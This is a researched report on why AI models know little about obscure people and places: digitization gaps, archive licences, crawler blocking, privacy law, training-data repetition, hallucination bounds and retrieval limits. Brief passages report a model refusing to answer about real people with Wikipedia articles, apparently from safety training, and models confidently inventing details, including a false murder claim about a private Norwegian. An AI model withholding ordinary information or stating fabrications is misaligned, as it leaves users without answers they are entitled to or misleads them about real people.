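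In exchange, readers got 44 million searchable pages in ten years. But the library could not share the text with researchers who wanted to analyse it in bulk. *UK Newspaper Data*, a guide from around that time, explains that most such studies used an older collection of about 3 million pages because its data was easier to get.

When the contract came up for extension, the library negotiated ownership of the derived data and the right to digitize some titles itself. In 2021 it also began making a million pages a year free to view, starting with just over 2% of the archive. DC Thomson's *Findmypast Renews Landmark Partnership with the British Library* reports that 4 million of more than 90 million pages are free, or about 4%. The renewed agreement runs for five years and is to add another 70 million pages.

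Developers cannot get the text in bulk through free viewing, but the library separately publishes the text of some titles for any use. Findmypast cannot open the whole archive because the British Newspaper Archive depends on licences from publishers such as Reach and National World for most of its twentieth-century papers.

American companies set similar limits. Ancestry's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May 12, also apply to Newspapers.com and the burial database Find a Grave. Users may not train or fine-tune any AI model on the content, or collect it by any method that exceeds "intended standard human use". The terms also cover public-domain documents, and users must get written permission to use more than a small number of them.

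A company can impose such conditions even on a public-domain document, because it controls access to its own copy. The Legal Genealogist's *MyHeritage adds and Ancestry clarifies AI limits* explains that this is a matter of contract law, and that users must accept the terms or stay off the site. The contract generally binds only the people who agree to it, so if a library has put its own scan of a newspaper online without restrictions, a developer can use that scan instead of the company's. The terms therefore matter most for newspapers that only one company has scanned, which are likely to include small-town weeklies.

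Some of the new terms restrict using AI to search records, as well as training AI on them. In April 2026 the family-history company MyHeritage banned AI tools from collecting data on its site and subscribers from letting an AI agent use their accounts. It now licenses the site for "personal, non-commercial, and human use". A descendant of Ellen's sister who paid for a subscription would not be allowed to have an AI assistant search the site for her. According to The Legal Genealogist, it is unclear whether MyHeritage would object if she found the record herself and uploaded it to a chatbot.

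LexisNexis, which sells access to news and legal documents, prohibits both training on its material and uploading it to AI tools without written approval. ProQuest, whose databases many universities subscribe to, offers a separate text-mining service, TDM Studio, that includes current and historical newspapers. Stanford's business school generally reserves such sources for faculty and doctoral research. It warns that some vendors forbid putting library material into an AI program, and offers to check the licence first. People with no university affiliation usually can't use these services.

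### Blocking the crawlers

AI companies collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A website's owner can ask particular crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore this request, so many sites also use software that tries to detect and block automated visitors.

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, measured how quickly such requests were spreading among the websites in C4, a large collection of web text that many developers had used for training. Within a year, website owners had fully restricted about 5% of C4's text, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

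Libraries often block crawlers to keep their websites running. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab surveyed 43 libraries, archives, museums and similar organizations. Thirty-nine had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to crawlers gathering AI training data. Organizations with traffic problems were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

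Crawlers are especially likely to overload newspaper archives, which may create a new results page for every combination of name, place and date. A crawler that follows every link can request millions of these pages. The server then slows down or fails, and a descendant looking for a notice about an ancestor can't load it.

This problem has a fairly good technical solution. A library can offer its whole collection as a single download, as Boston Public Library and Harvard did, so developers do not have to request it page by page. It can still block crawlers that overload the search page. Smaller archives may need help, since preparing and hosting a large dataset also costs money.

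Some news publishers block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves web pages, because they worry that AI companies will take their articles from its copies. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, counted 241 news sites in nine countries that blocked at least one of the Archive's crawlers. USA Today Co., which owns many of America's local newspapers, ran 87% of those sites.

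Blocking a web archive could do more lasting damage than blocking an AI company. When a local paper closes, its website may vanish too, and many recent death notices never appeared in print. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab fears that historians will struggle to research the lives of people alive now. If no library has a copy of a notice from 2026, nobody will be able to read it later, even if copyright no longer restricts it.

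### Privacy and community control

The National Archives of the Netherlands holds files on about 425,000 people investigated after the Second World War on suspicion of collaborating with the German occupiers. Most of them never appeared in court. Access restrictions expired at the start of 2025, and a project had been preparing to put scans of the files online. The Dutch data protection authority warned that this would break privacy law, partly because some of the people in the files might still be alive. In January 2025 the project published a searchable list of suspects' names, but the files stayed offline.

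This compromise protects the witnesses, victims and relatives who appear in the files, but it makes the accusation easier to find than the evidence. Someone who searches for a grandfather learns that he was a suspect, but has to consult the file to learn whether investigators dropped the case. An AI system with access only to the list couldn't tell either, and a careless summary could turn "suspected" into "guilty".

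People also ask publishers and search engines to hide old news reports. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled on a complaint from Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still brought up 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of property to pay his debts. It held that Google could be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name. The notices could stay on the newspaper's site, where a historian who knew the date could still find them even though an employer searching for his name would not.

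In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights went further in *Hurbain v. Belgium*, accepting an order that required the newspaper *Le Soir* to replace a driver's name with a letter in the online version of a 1994 article about a fatal crash. The print edition did not change. Some American newspapers consider similar requests voluntarily, including *The Boston Globe*, which set up a process for them in 2021.

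These remedies are much easier to apply to retrieval than to what a model has learned. An AI system that looks up the article finds the version without the name, but a model trained on the original may still connect the driver with the crash. The Norwegian agreement has the same weakness, since deleting an article from the library's collection does not remove it from models that people have already downloaded.

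European data protection law generally covers only the living, so it would not protect Ellen or the driver's victim. Their relatives may have interests of their own, for example if a record mentions an inherited illness or reveals that the man someone called their father was not their biological father.

Some Indigenous communities have rules about knowledge that copyright and privacy law do not recognize. They may restrict a song or photograph to one family, to people of one sex, or to those who have gone through a ceremony, while a university or an anthropologist's estate may legally own the recording. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles, which call for Indigenous peoples to benefit from data about them and to have authority over its use.

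Mukurtu, a free system for managing digital archives, can apply such rules. It grew out of work with the Warumungu community in Australia's Northern Territory. Communities use it to decide who can see each item, so a photograph might be visible to only one family. A search tool could follow the same settings by checking who is asking, but a model trained on the archive has no dependable way to do this.

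Communities that control their records can still share some of them. The first issue of the *Navajo Times* expressed the hope of giving Navajo people "an ever-increasing flow of information". A community might want its newspaper to be as widely available as possible but its ceremonial recordings to stay within the community.

### Should the gaps be filled?

The case for opening more records begins with local newspapers, which the Harvard Library Innovation Lab describes as public data. The lab gives examples from environmental history. A local reporter may have documented a paper mill ruining a river when the company's own archive conceals it. Where officials denied that a site was contaminated, a town's obituaries may together reveal a cluster of early deaths, even though each one would interest mainly one family.

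Robbins, in *What escapes containment is less valuable*, argues that AI systems reason badly about public affairs because they learn mostly from finished, national-level accounts. The main example is fraud in Minnesota's daycare subsidies. A local television station reported on it in 2013, and a 2019 state audit described conflicts between the officials responsible for investigating it. Robbins argues that when the story became national news in late 2025, much of the coverage replaced these administrative details with claims about Somali culture. Robbins didn't test whether a model with the local reports would explain the fraud better, but such a model would at least have the necessary names and dates.

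Opening records could also make coverage fairer. A mayor mentioned in a hundred notices loses little coverage when an archive is closed, but someone mentioned in only one can lose all of it.

But someone has to pay for the scanning. At the rate of Virginia's 2026 grant, about three dollars a page, the 70 million pages that Findmypast plans to add would cost around $210 million, or 84 times what the American newspaper programme planned to spend on awards in 2026. Findmypast probably pays much less per page because of its scale, but a library would still struggle to replace its money. If anyone could copy the whole archive on the day it appeared, fewer people might subscribe, and the next 70 million pages might not be scanned.

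This is a good argument for a period of exclusive use, but not for an indefinite one. A company that scanned an 1860 newspaper fifteen years ago has had time to recover the cost, and it did not write the newspaper. Libraries could agree with the company in advance on a date when the text becomes free, and the company could keep charging for newer scans, family trees and better search tools. Where publishers own the copyright, a government can pay them, as Norway has done. AI companies can also contribute. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta helped fund the Massachusetts dataset, which anyone can download.

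Money doesn't resolve the question of consent. Ellen's sister may have placed the notice herself and wanted the whole town to read it, but she was thinking of a few thousand neighbours over a week, not a permanent record that anyone in the world could query. A labourer who told magistrates about his marriage and employers had much less choice, because he needed poor relief. Filling the gap in coverage could therefore expose people who had little privacy in life, while richer families keep their letters private.

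Leaving the labourer out also has drawbacks. His descendants may have no other account of him, and AI systems would learn about parish relief mostly from the people who administered it. Two hundred years later, it is hard to identify anyone his answers could harm. The case for exclusion is stronger for a woman who gave evidence in a rape trial in 1985, because she may still be alive and her children almost certainly are.

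Being hard to find can protect people. In 1989 the US Supreme Court used the phrase "practical obscurity" for information that is technically public but scattered across courthouses and police stations. The case concerned FBI summaries of people's criminal records, and the court found a privacy interest in keeping those scattered facts from being compiled. An AI system with access to every local newspaper could produce such a summary about almost anyone in seconds. For a living person with an old conviction, or someone hiding from a violent former partner, the protection from a gap in coverage may outweigh any benefit of filling it.

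Strong limits seem worth keeping on records about living people and on material that a community has chosen to restrict. There is much less reason to restrict death notices from 1912. For records between these cases, a system that looks records up is usually safer than one trained on them, because an archive can correct or withdraw a record and check who is asking for it. Robbins also prefers searchable archives, because training would blend local reports into the same general summaries that those reports ought to correct.

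Retrieval can also harm people by making forgotten court reports easier to find. An archive could reduce this risk by leaving recent criminal cases out of name searches, much as European search engines do on request. But people will still ask AI systems about those whose records are closed. If a model answers without a record, it may make false claims about someone whose privacy the closure was meant to protect.

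## What do AI models get wrong about little-known people and places?

Suppose Ellen Marsh's notice survived every earlier step and a developer included it in a model's training data. A descendant asks the model about her with its search tools switched off, so it can answer only from what it learned in training. The model will probably still fail to give her age or her sister's name, and it may give wrong ones without any sign of doubt.

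### Why one mention is seldom enough

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Training software compares its predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens slightly more likely. Ellen's notice supplies about fifty predictions, only one or two of which involve her age. Other texts then change the same parameters billions of times, reinforcing facts that keep reappearing, but not Ellen's age. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a further disadvantage for unusual names, which the software splits into fragments that also occur in many other words.

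In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition in training data affects what models know, using models that are now long out of date. For each of thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

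To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had mostly failed to learn those answers.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues wrote 14,000 questions from Wikidata entries and ranked the subjects by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time and a far smaller model was right 15% of the time. GPT-3's larger size helped mainly with popular subjects.

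Unlike those two studies, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) controlled how often a particular person appeared in the training text, by inserting biographies of invented people between 1 and 256 times. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens recalled the biographies less well than one trained on 100 billion. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model didn't recall them.

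The wording of the question also mattered. After training on 16 copies of a biography, one model could almost always pick out a missing detail if the prompt included the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name, as in "Who was Ellen Marsh?" For biographies that appeared many times, the larger model answered name-only questions better if it had been trained on different paraphrases instead of exact copies. Several independent records of Ellen would therefore probably help more than several reprints of one notice.

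Commercial models train on far more text than this. Wei and colleagues put the training data for Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the size of their own larger collection. That would dilute a single notice further, but larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize something, so the experiment can't show how a leading model would treat Ellen.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

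Recent models store many rare facts that they fail to recall when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without that text, in different wordings and in both directions. They also repeated the questions with reasoning switched on, so the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

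| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 83% | about 96% |

Storage was nearly complete for both groups, and most of the difference between them came from recall. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

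GPT-5 also recalled 82.9% of stored facts when a question followed the order of the article, but 74% when the question reversed it. If Ellen's notice names her before her sister, a descendant who knows only the sister's name and asks who her siblings were is asking in the harder direction.

These results are encouraging for minor rivers and forgotten politicians but probably don't extend to Ellen. Developers favour Wikipedia as training material, and many other websites copy it, so even a little-read article may appear many times in a model's training data. Reasoning also helps much less with facts that a model hasn't stored. In models built to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of facts that they had apparently never stored.

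### The birthday argument

An obituary may be the only text that gives an ordinary person's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use such facts to estimate how often a base model must be wrong. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as a chatbot.

Suppose that a training collection contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, 800 about people whose birthdays appear repeatedly and 200 about people whose birthdays appear only once. If one more such statement were added, the chance that it would concern a new person is about 20%, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and uses the share of statements that appear only once. A base model trained on this collection has no information about new people's birthdays. If it gives dates as readily as its training text does, it has to guess, and a guess is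 wrong 364 times out of 365. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 200 people who appear only once in the training text indicate how many others are missing from it altogether. The model can still be right about those 200, and with perfect memory it would get all of them right. If it did train on Ellen's notice, it could give her age correctly, although the experiments on repetition suggest that it often won't.

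The full result says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that appear only once, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is roughly how far its probabilities are from how often things are true. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With *s* at 0.20 and 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is about 0.18 minus δ. With one million examples, it falls to about 0.08 minus δ because the third term is much larger. With the 1,000 statements in the illustration, the formula gives no useful minimum.

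The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer, and that nothing else in the text hints at that answer. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but nationality and religion don't, because a model can guess that someone called Bridget Nolan was Irish and Catholic and will often be right. The minimum therefore applies best to details that identify a particular person, such as dates and house numbers.

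An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), left out questions and "I don't know" answers, and assumed that plausible statements vastly outnumber true ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version's basic bound guarantees nothing once the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

A finished chatbot still doesn't have to give false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer from a fixed list of facts and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a birthday, though it would be badly calibrated in the proof's sense. They argue that chatbots keep guessing largely because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know".

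### How much recent models know about obscure subjects

In *Beyond Questions*, a benchmark paper first posted in May 2026, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave models the name of a subject and asked for every fact they could produce about it. The researchers compared the answers with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web pages. Recall is the share of the facts in those sources that the model produced, and precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources supported.

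They also divided subjects by the number of statements on their Wikidata pages and tested 200 from each group.

| Wikidata statements | Share of all subjects | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 62% | 24.2% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 51.2% |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 28.5% | 74.5% | 27.7% | 51.0% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 38.7% | 79.2% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

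GPT-5.4 made fewer statements about the less documented subjects, but they were nearly as reliable as its statements about the others. DeepSeek also made fewer statements about the less documented subjects, and those were less reliable. A precision of 75.7% means that about a quarter of the statements were unsupported, not that they were all false, because some were merely absent from the passages that the checking software consulted. In the main test, on 500 subjects of all kinds, the passages supported 84.4% of GPT-5.4's statements and contradicted 6.7%, and the rest could have been true or false.

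Even the least documented subjects in the test had at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, about nine times the length of Ellen's notice. Most people who have ever lived are less documented than that, so GPT-5.4's precision may not hold steady for them.

The models also did worst on people out of the ten kinds of subject that Giordano and Razniewski compared, which included plants, places and works of art. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of the 100 people, although all of them had Wikipedia articles. The researchers suspect that safety training taught it to avoid talking about individuals. Its recall for people was 13.5%, close to DeepSeek's 12.6%, but the sources supported 82% of its statements and only 35% of DeepSeek's. A family historian would learn about as much from either model but would have to discard far more of DeepSeek's statements.

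The researchers compared GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, with eight earlier OpenAI models on 200 subjects. A combined score for precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.234, below its predecessor's 0.417, because it stated far fewer facts, though those facts were the most accurate of any model's. The comparison doesn't break down GPT-5.5's results by how well documented the subjects were, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 improved on the obscure ones.

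### How later training affects confident errors

After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues examined how this further training changes the model's errors. They put 22,267 factual questions to five open models, each in a base version and a version with the further training. They counted an answer as near-certain if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%.

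| Model | Near-certain wrong answers, base | Near-certain wrong answers, after later training | Wrong share of near-certain answers, base | Wrong share, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After the later training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many near-certain wrong answers. They also gave more near-certain right answers, so the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, shown in the last two columns, is a fairer measure of lost reliability. That share rose from about one in thirty for the base models to between one in ten and one in four after the later training.

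These errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, which includes many minor historical figures. When the researchers asked the same questions ten more times with some randomness in the output, the same false name kept coming back for 68.4% of the errors. A descendant who checks an answer by asking again may therefore get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

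Part of the effect came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed it in tests on three models, the later versions still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base versions. Limiting how far training could push a model towards its preferred answer cut these errors by up to 35%.

All five models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. GPT-5.4's empty lists suggest that later training can also make a model say less about people. The effect seems to depend on what developers reward, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about test scores.

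### Invented details

Adam Kalai has used himself as an example of someone AI models get wrong. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for him in three attempts, all wrong, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Three chatbots also gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, dating it to 2002, 2005 and 2007 and placing it at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. None had the right title or year. When answers vary this much, a careful user at least has a reason to doubt them.

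Models also describe things that do not exist. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 subjects, such as the Valdora Strait, and told the models to return an empty list for anything they didn't know. GPT-5.4 nonetheless produced 213 statements about 22 of them. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 statements about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91. Models might well invent statements about a made-up ancestor too, but the subjects tested were mostly places, institutions and products.

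The consequences can be serious for a living person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. According to a complaint the privacy group noyb filed in 2025, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also correctly gave his home town and number of children, which would have made it more convincing to a neighbour.

False details are hardest to notice when they are nearly right. One model in the benchmark gave Mikhail Pashnin the correct day and month of birth but the wrong year, 1986 instead of 1989. In family history, a three-year error can lead a researcher to match a person with someone else's baptism record.

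### People who share a name

A model that has read about two women named Ellen Marsh may say that one was married to the other's husband. This kind of mistake seems especially likely with obscure subjects. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chronicles of RIDIC* that less popular subjects share their names more often, and counted eight Colorado Rivers on the English Wikipedia. Villages and labourers probably share names at least as often as rivers do.

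In a 2023 lawsuit, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, complained that Microsoft's Bing had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. But Bing was summarizing web pages, so the case doesn't show that a model merged the two men in its stored knowledge.

There is little evidence on how often models' stored knowledge confuses people who share a name, partly because tests tend to avoid such cases. Giordano and Razniewski removed subjects with ambiguous names, which makes answers easier to mark but excludes many of the cases that would worry a genealogist. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built a database of 1.6 million subjects from a model's answers and checked samples by hand to see whether entries with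 the same name had been combined correctly. This checks their method of sorting the answers, which could work perfectly even if the model had already mixed up two people. A direct test would be to ask a model about pairs of documented namesakes and count how often it attributed one person's details to the other.

### Typical details in place of real ones

When a model lacks a fact about someone, its most likely output is often whatever is common among similar people. Badhe and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that describes someone born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant. There is also evidence of this pattern in models' real answers.

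Mallen and colleagues found that when a question had few possible answers, such as one about a colour, models often gave the most common answer, such as "red". On questions about countries, models did almost as well for obscure subjects as for popular ones. The researchers think this is because the models were picking up clues in the subjects' names.

Such guesses fail when the subject doesn't fit the pattern. In the benchmark by Giordano and Razniewski, a model described Marie-Françoise Plissart, a Belgian photographer, as French. Her French-sounding name could easily have caused the mistake, though the output can't prove it. GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the Wikipedia article contradicts both claims. Goff was a famous architect who taught in Norman, so the two false details are plausible together.

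Braslavski and colleagues also found that models used a narrower vocabulary in whole answers about less popular disasters and rivers than in those about famous ones, but there was little difference for cars. The models could have been repeating stock phrases about heavy rain and damaged homes, or there could have been few distinctive events to describe.

A model might write that Ellen was a widow who took in washing to support several children. Many laundresses lived like that, so a reader who knows the period could find the answer persuasive. If Ellen had never married and ran a business with six employees, the model would have described a typical laundress instead of her.

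### Are models worse about some places?

Several studies have found that models are more accurate about rich Western countries. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi's *WorldBench* (2024) tested 20 models on World Bank statistics for individual countries, and the average error was about 1.5 times as large for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. Braslavski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shafayat and others in which models wrote more accurately about people from the Western world, whatever language they used. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse with festivals in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

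The results from RiDiC, the dataset that Braslavski and colleagues built, are less clear. It contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. Three models described each one, and software checked their statements against Wikipedia. These are GPT-5's scores in English:

| Subjects | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 55% | 78% | none tested |
| Americas | 62% | 66% | 71% |
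| Asia, Australia and Oceania | 56% | 69% | 61% |
| Europe | 45% | 74% | 69% |
| Most-viewed on Wikipedia | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| Least-viewed on Wikipedia | 50% | 63% | 63% |

Among the continents, Europe had the worst results for rivers and Africa had the best for disasters. The researchers conclude there is no clear geographic bias. In all three categories, the gap between the most- and least-viewed subjects was wider than the gap between the best and worst continents.

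This is weak evidence that models treat places equally. Only 18 of the disasters were in Africa. The regional scores also mix famous and obscure subjects in different proportions, so a continent with more well-known rivers has an advantage. Continents are also large units, and the researchers suggest that differences may be greater between countries.

How subjects entered the dataset may matter more. Wikidata lists about 426,000 rivers, but only about 41,000 have an English Wikipedia article, and fewer than 18,000 of those have more than a stub. The test drew on this last group. If few people have written about a region, the test leaves out most of its rivers and includes only those with the best coverage. *WorldBench* avoids this problem by using the same questions for every country, although it tests knowledge of national statistics, which is very different from knowledge of local history.

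GPT-5's overall scores were much lower in Chinese (38% to 42%) than in English (55% to 67%). Some of the gap came from how the answers were checked, because the Chinese Wikipedia has less material to confirm a correct statement. In a separate trial on translated text, the checking software scored Chinese answers almost eight percentage points lower than human judges did.

Differences between countries seem real, but their size depends on the subject and the language. None of these studies compares towns within a country, where digitizing a single newspaper could matter most.

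### A test with similar towns

Badhe and colleagues state that models do worse on the history of communities whose records were digitized late or unevenly. This is a reasonable inference, because models learn facts better when more training documents mention them, and some towns have far more digitized text than others. Neither their survey nor the experiments described above measured the link between a town's scanned records and a model's accuracy about that town. The Norwegian newspaper experiment came close to testing this, but it tested general skills instead of local facts.

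Researchers could check this with the Massachusetts newspaper dataset of August 2026. They could pair towns whose newspapers are in the dataset with towns whose newspapers exist only on microfilm, matching them by population, the number of newspapers they once had, and the length of their Wikipedia articles. For both groups, they would write questions from notices printed before 1931, using the microfilm where there are no scans. The answers should be hard to guess, such as ages, street names and the names of surviving relatives, and the questions should stay private so that they don't end up in later training data.

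The researchers would put the questions to two models from the same developer, one trained before the release and one afterwards with the dataset included. Search would be off. The newer model may be better in general, so the measure that matters is the difference between the two groups' gains:

effect = (digitized towns after − digitized towns before) − (other towns after − other towns before).

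Suppose that accuracy rises from 3% to 6% for the digitized towns and from 3% to 4% for the others, an effect of two percentage points. The test would need about 3,000 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, and more if answers from the same town tend to be right or wrong together. Questions about invented residents would show whether the newer model had learned more or just declined to answer less often.

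This test could go wrong in several ways. Some of the pages had older machine transcriptions online before August, so the first model may already have learned from them, which would make the test understate the effect. Developers of commercial models seldom disclose whether they used a particular dataset. Towns with digitized newspapers may also have more active historical societies, which publish web pages of their own.

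A more expensive version would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could train an open model twice, much as Kandpal and colleagues did, and the second time add the newspapers of a randomly chosen half of the towns. Random choice would make the two groups of towns alike on average, even in ways nobody measured.

Either version should include facts that appeared in one issue, in five and in twenty. The *Hubble* results suggest that a model might learn the name of a grocer who advertised every week but not that of a laundress mentioned in a single notice. If so, adding a town's newspapers to the training data would improve answers about its shopkeepers and councillors, but answering questions about Ellen would still require a system that can look up the page.

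## Does giving a model search close the gap?

A search tool needs only one copy of a document, so if Ellen Marsh's notice is online with her name intact, search is by far the better way to reach it. But search can't return a page that nobody has scanned. Of the thousand invented notices like hers, only 38 ended up openly available online with the right name. A perfect search tool could find those 38, plus perhaps ten more in which OCR had garbled the name but left the street and age readable. It would miss the other 952.

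### From a question to an answer

Archibot, an assistant that answers questions using the European Parliament's archives, is a useful example of retrieval because its settings are public. Delépine (2025) describes them step by step in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into overlapping chunks of about 300 tokens. Another program turns each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The chunks, their embeddings and details such as title and year go into an index.

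The system searches the index in two ways for each question. A keyword search looks for the names in the question and returns its 10 best results. A semantic search turns the question into an embedding too, and returns the 20 results whose embeddings are closest to it. Another program reranks these 30 results and keeps at most eight, dropping any that score less than 40% of the top score. A language model then writes an answer from the remaining results.

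Suppose an archive in Ellen's county copied this design. Her notice would not be in the index if nobody had scanned it, or if the only scan were behind a login. If OCR had turned "Marsh" into "Walsh", the keyword search would miss it, though the semantic search might still find it if the descendant mentioned a laundress and the street name. Her notice is about fifty tokens long, so a chunk might hold six death notices, and the embedding would blend all six. If the newspaper had mentioned forty people called Marsh, the notice would also have to rank above most of the other mentions to reach the final eight. Even if it did, the model could make a mistake, such as reporting the address of the man in the next notice as Ellen's.

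The 40% rule compares results only with each other, so it keeps some even when all of them are irrelevant. If the best result scores 0.90, the system drops anything below 0.36. If the index contains nothing about Ellen and the best result scores 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.02, and up to eight irrelevant passages can reach the model. The system needs another safeguard, usually an instruction telling the model to decline when the passages don't contain the answer.

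### Documents that are in the index but hard to find

Semantic search can also miss a document that is in the collection. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using a large random sample of Wikidata subjects that have English Wikipedia articles. The opening paragraph of each article was the document to find, and the queries came from related subjects. For example, a church called St Martin's might be linked to Romanesque architecture, so a search based on the paragraph about Romanesque architecture should return the paragraph about the church.

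For each query, the researchers put the right paragraph among 799 others that had no direct link to the query. They then checked whether the retriever, the program that does the searching, ranked it in the top 50. A subject's score is the share of its related queries that found it:

score = (queries that return the subject in the top 50) / (all its related queries).

Contriever, an older retriever, averaged about 0.11. Randomly ordering the 800 paragraphs would put the right one in the top 50 about 6% of the time, so Contriever did less than twice as well as chance. Newer retrievers such as ReasonIR found many more subjects but still consistently missed some. A small program given only a subject's embedding could predict whether its score would be low, middling or high with 65% to 80% accuracy.

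This test is harder than searching for a name. A descendant who searches for "Ellen Marsh" supplies words that are in the notice, so a keyword search can match them. The test is more like asking who worked in the town's laundries in 1912 and hoping the results include her. Every subject in the test also had a Wikipedia article, so it doesn't measure how well retrievers find people without one.

The researchers' remedy, ARGUS, processes documents before anyone searches them. It picks out the names in each document, predicts which will be hard to find, and looks those up in a reference collection of Wikipedia opening paragraphs. It then adds extra versions of the document, with this background included, to the index. Taghavi and colleagues tested ARGUS with eight retrievers on three sets of difficult search tasks. They measured results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 here and rises as relevant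 documents appear nearer the top. ARGUS raised scores by an average of 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 points for the top ten.

Those gains are useful, but they start from a low base. On one set of tasks, the retriever BGE-M3's top-five score rose from 10.2 to 12.5, an improvement of more than a fifth but still a poor result. The size of the gain depended on the background text. On part of the same set, adding random Wikipedia paragraphs raised BGE-M3's score from 10.4 to 10.9, while adding relevant ones for the hard-to-find names raised it to 13.9.

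Ellen has no Wikipedia paragraph for ARGUS to add. ARGUS looks names up by spelling, so it might attach a paragraph about another Marsh to her notice. A county archive could try using a town directory or a census index as the reference collection instead, which would at least contain people like her. The study didn't test this.

### Whose pages a web search returns

General chatbots usually rely on a search engine instead of keeping their own index of the web. They turn a question into one or more queries and choose among the results. They therefore can't find pages the search engine hasn't indexed, including those in most subscription newspaper archives.

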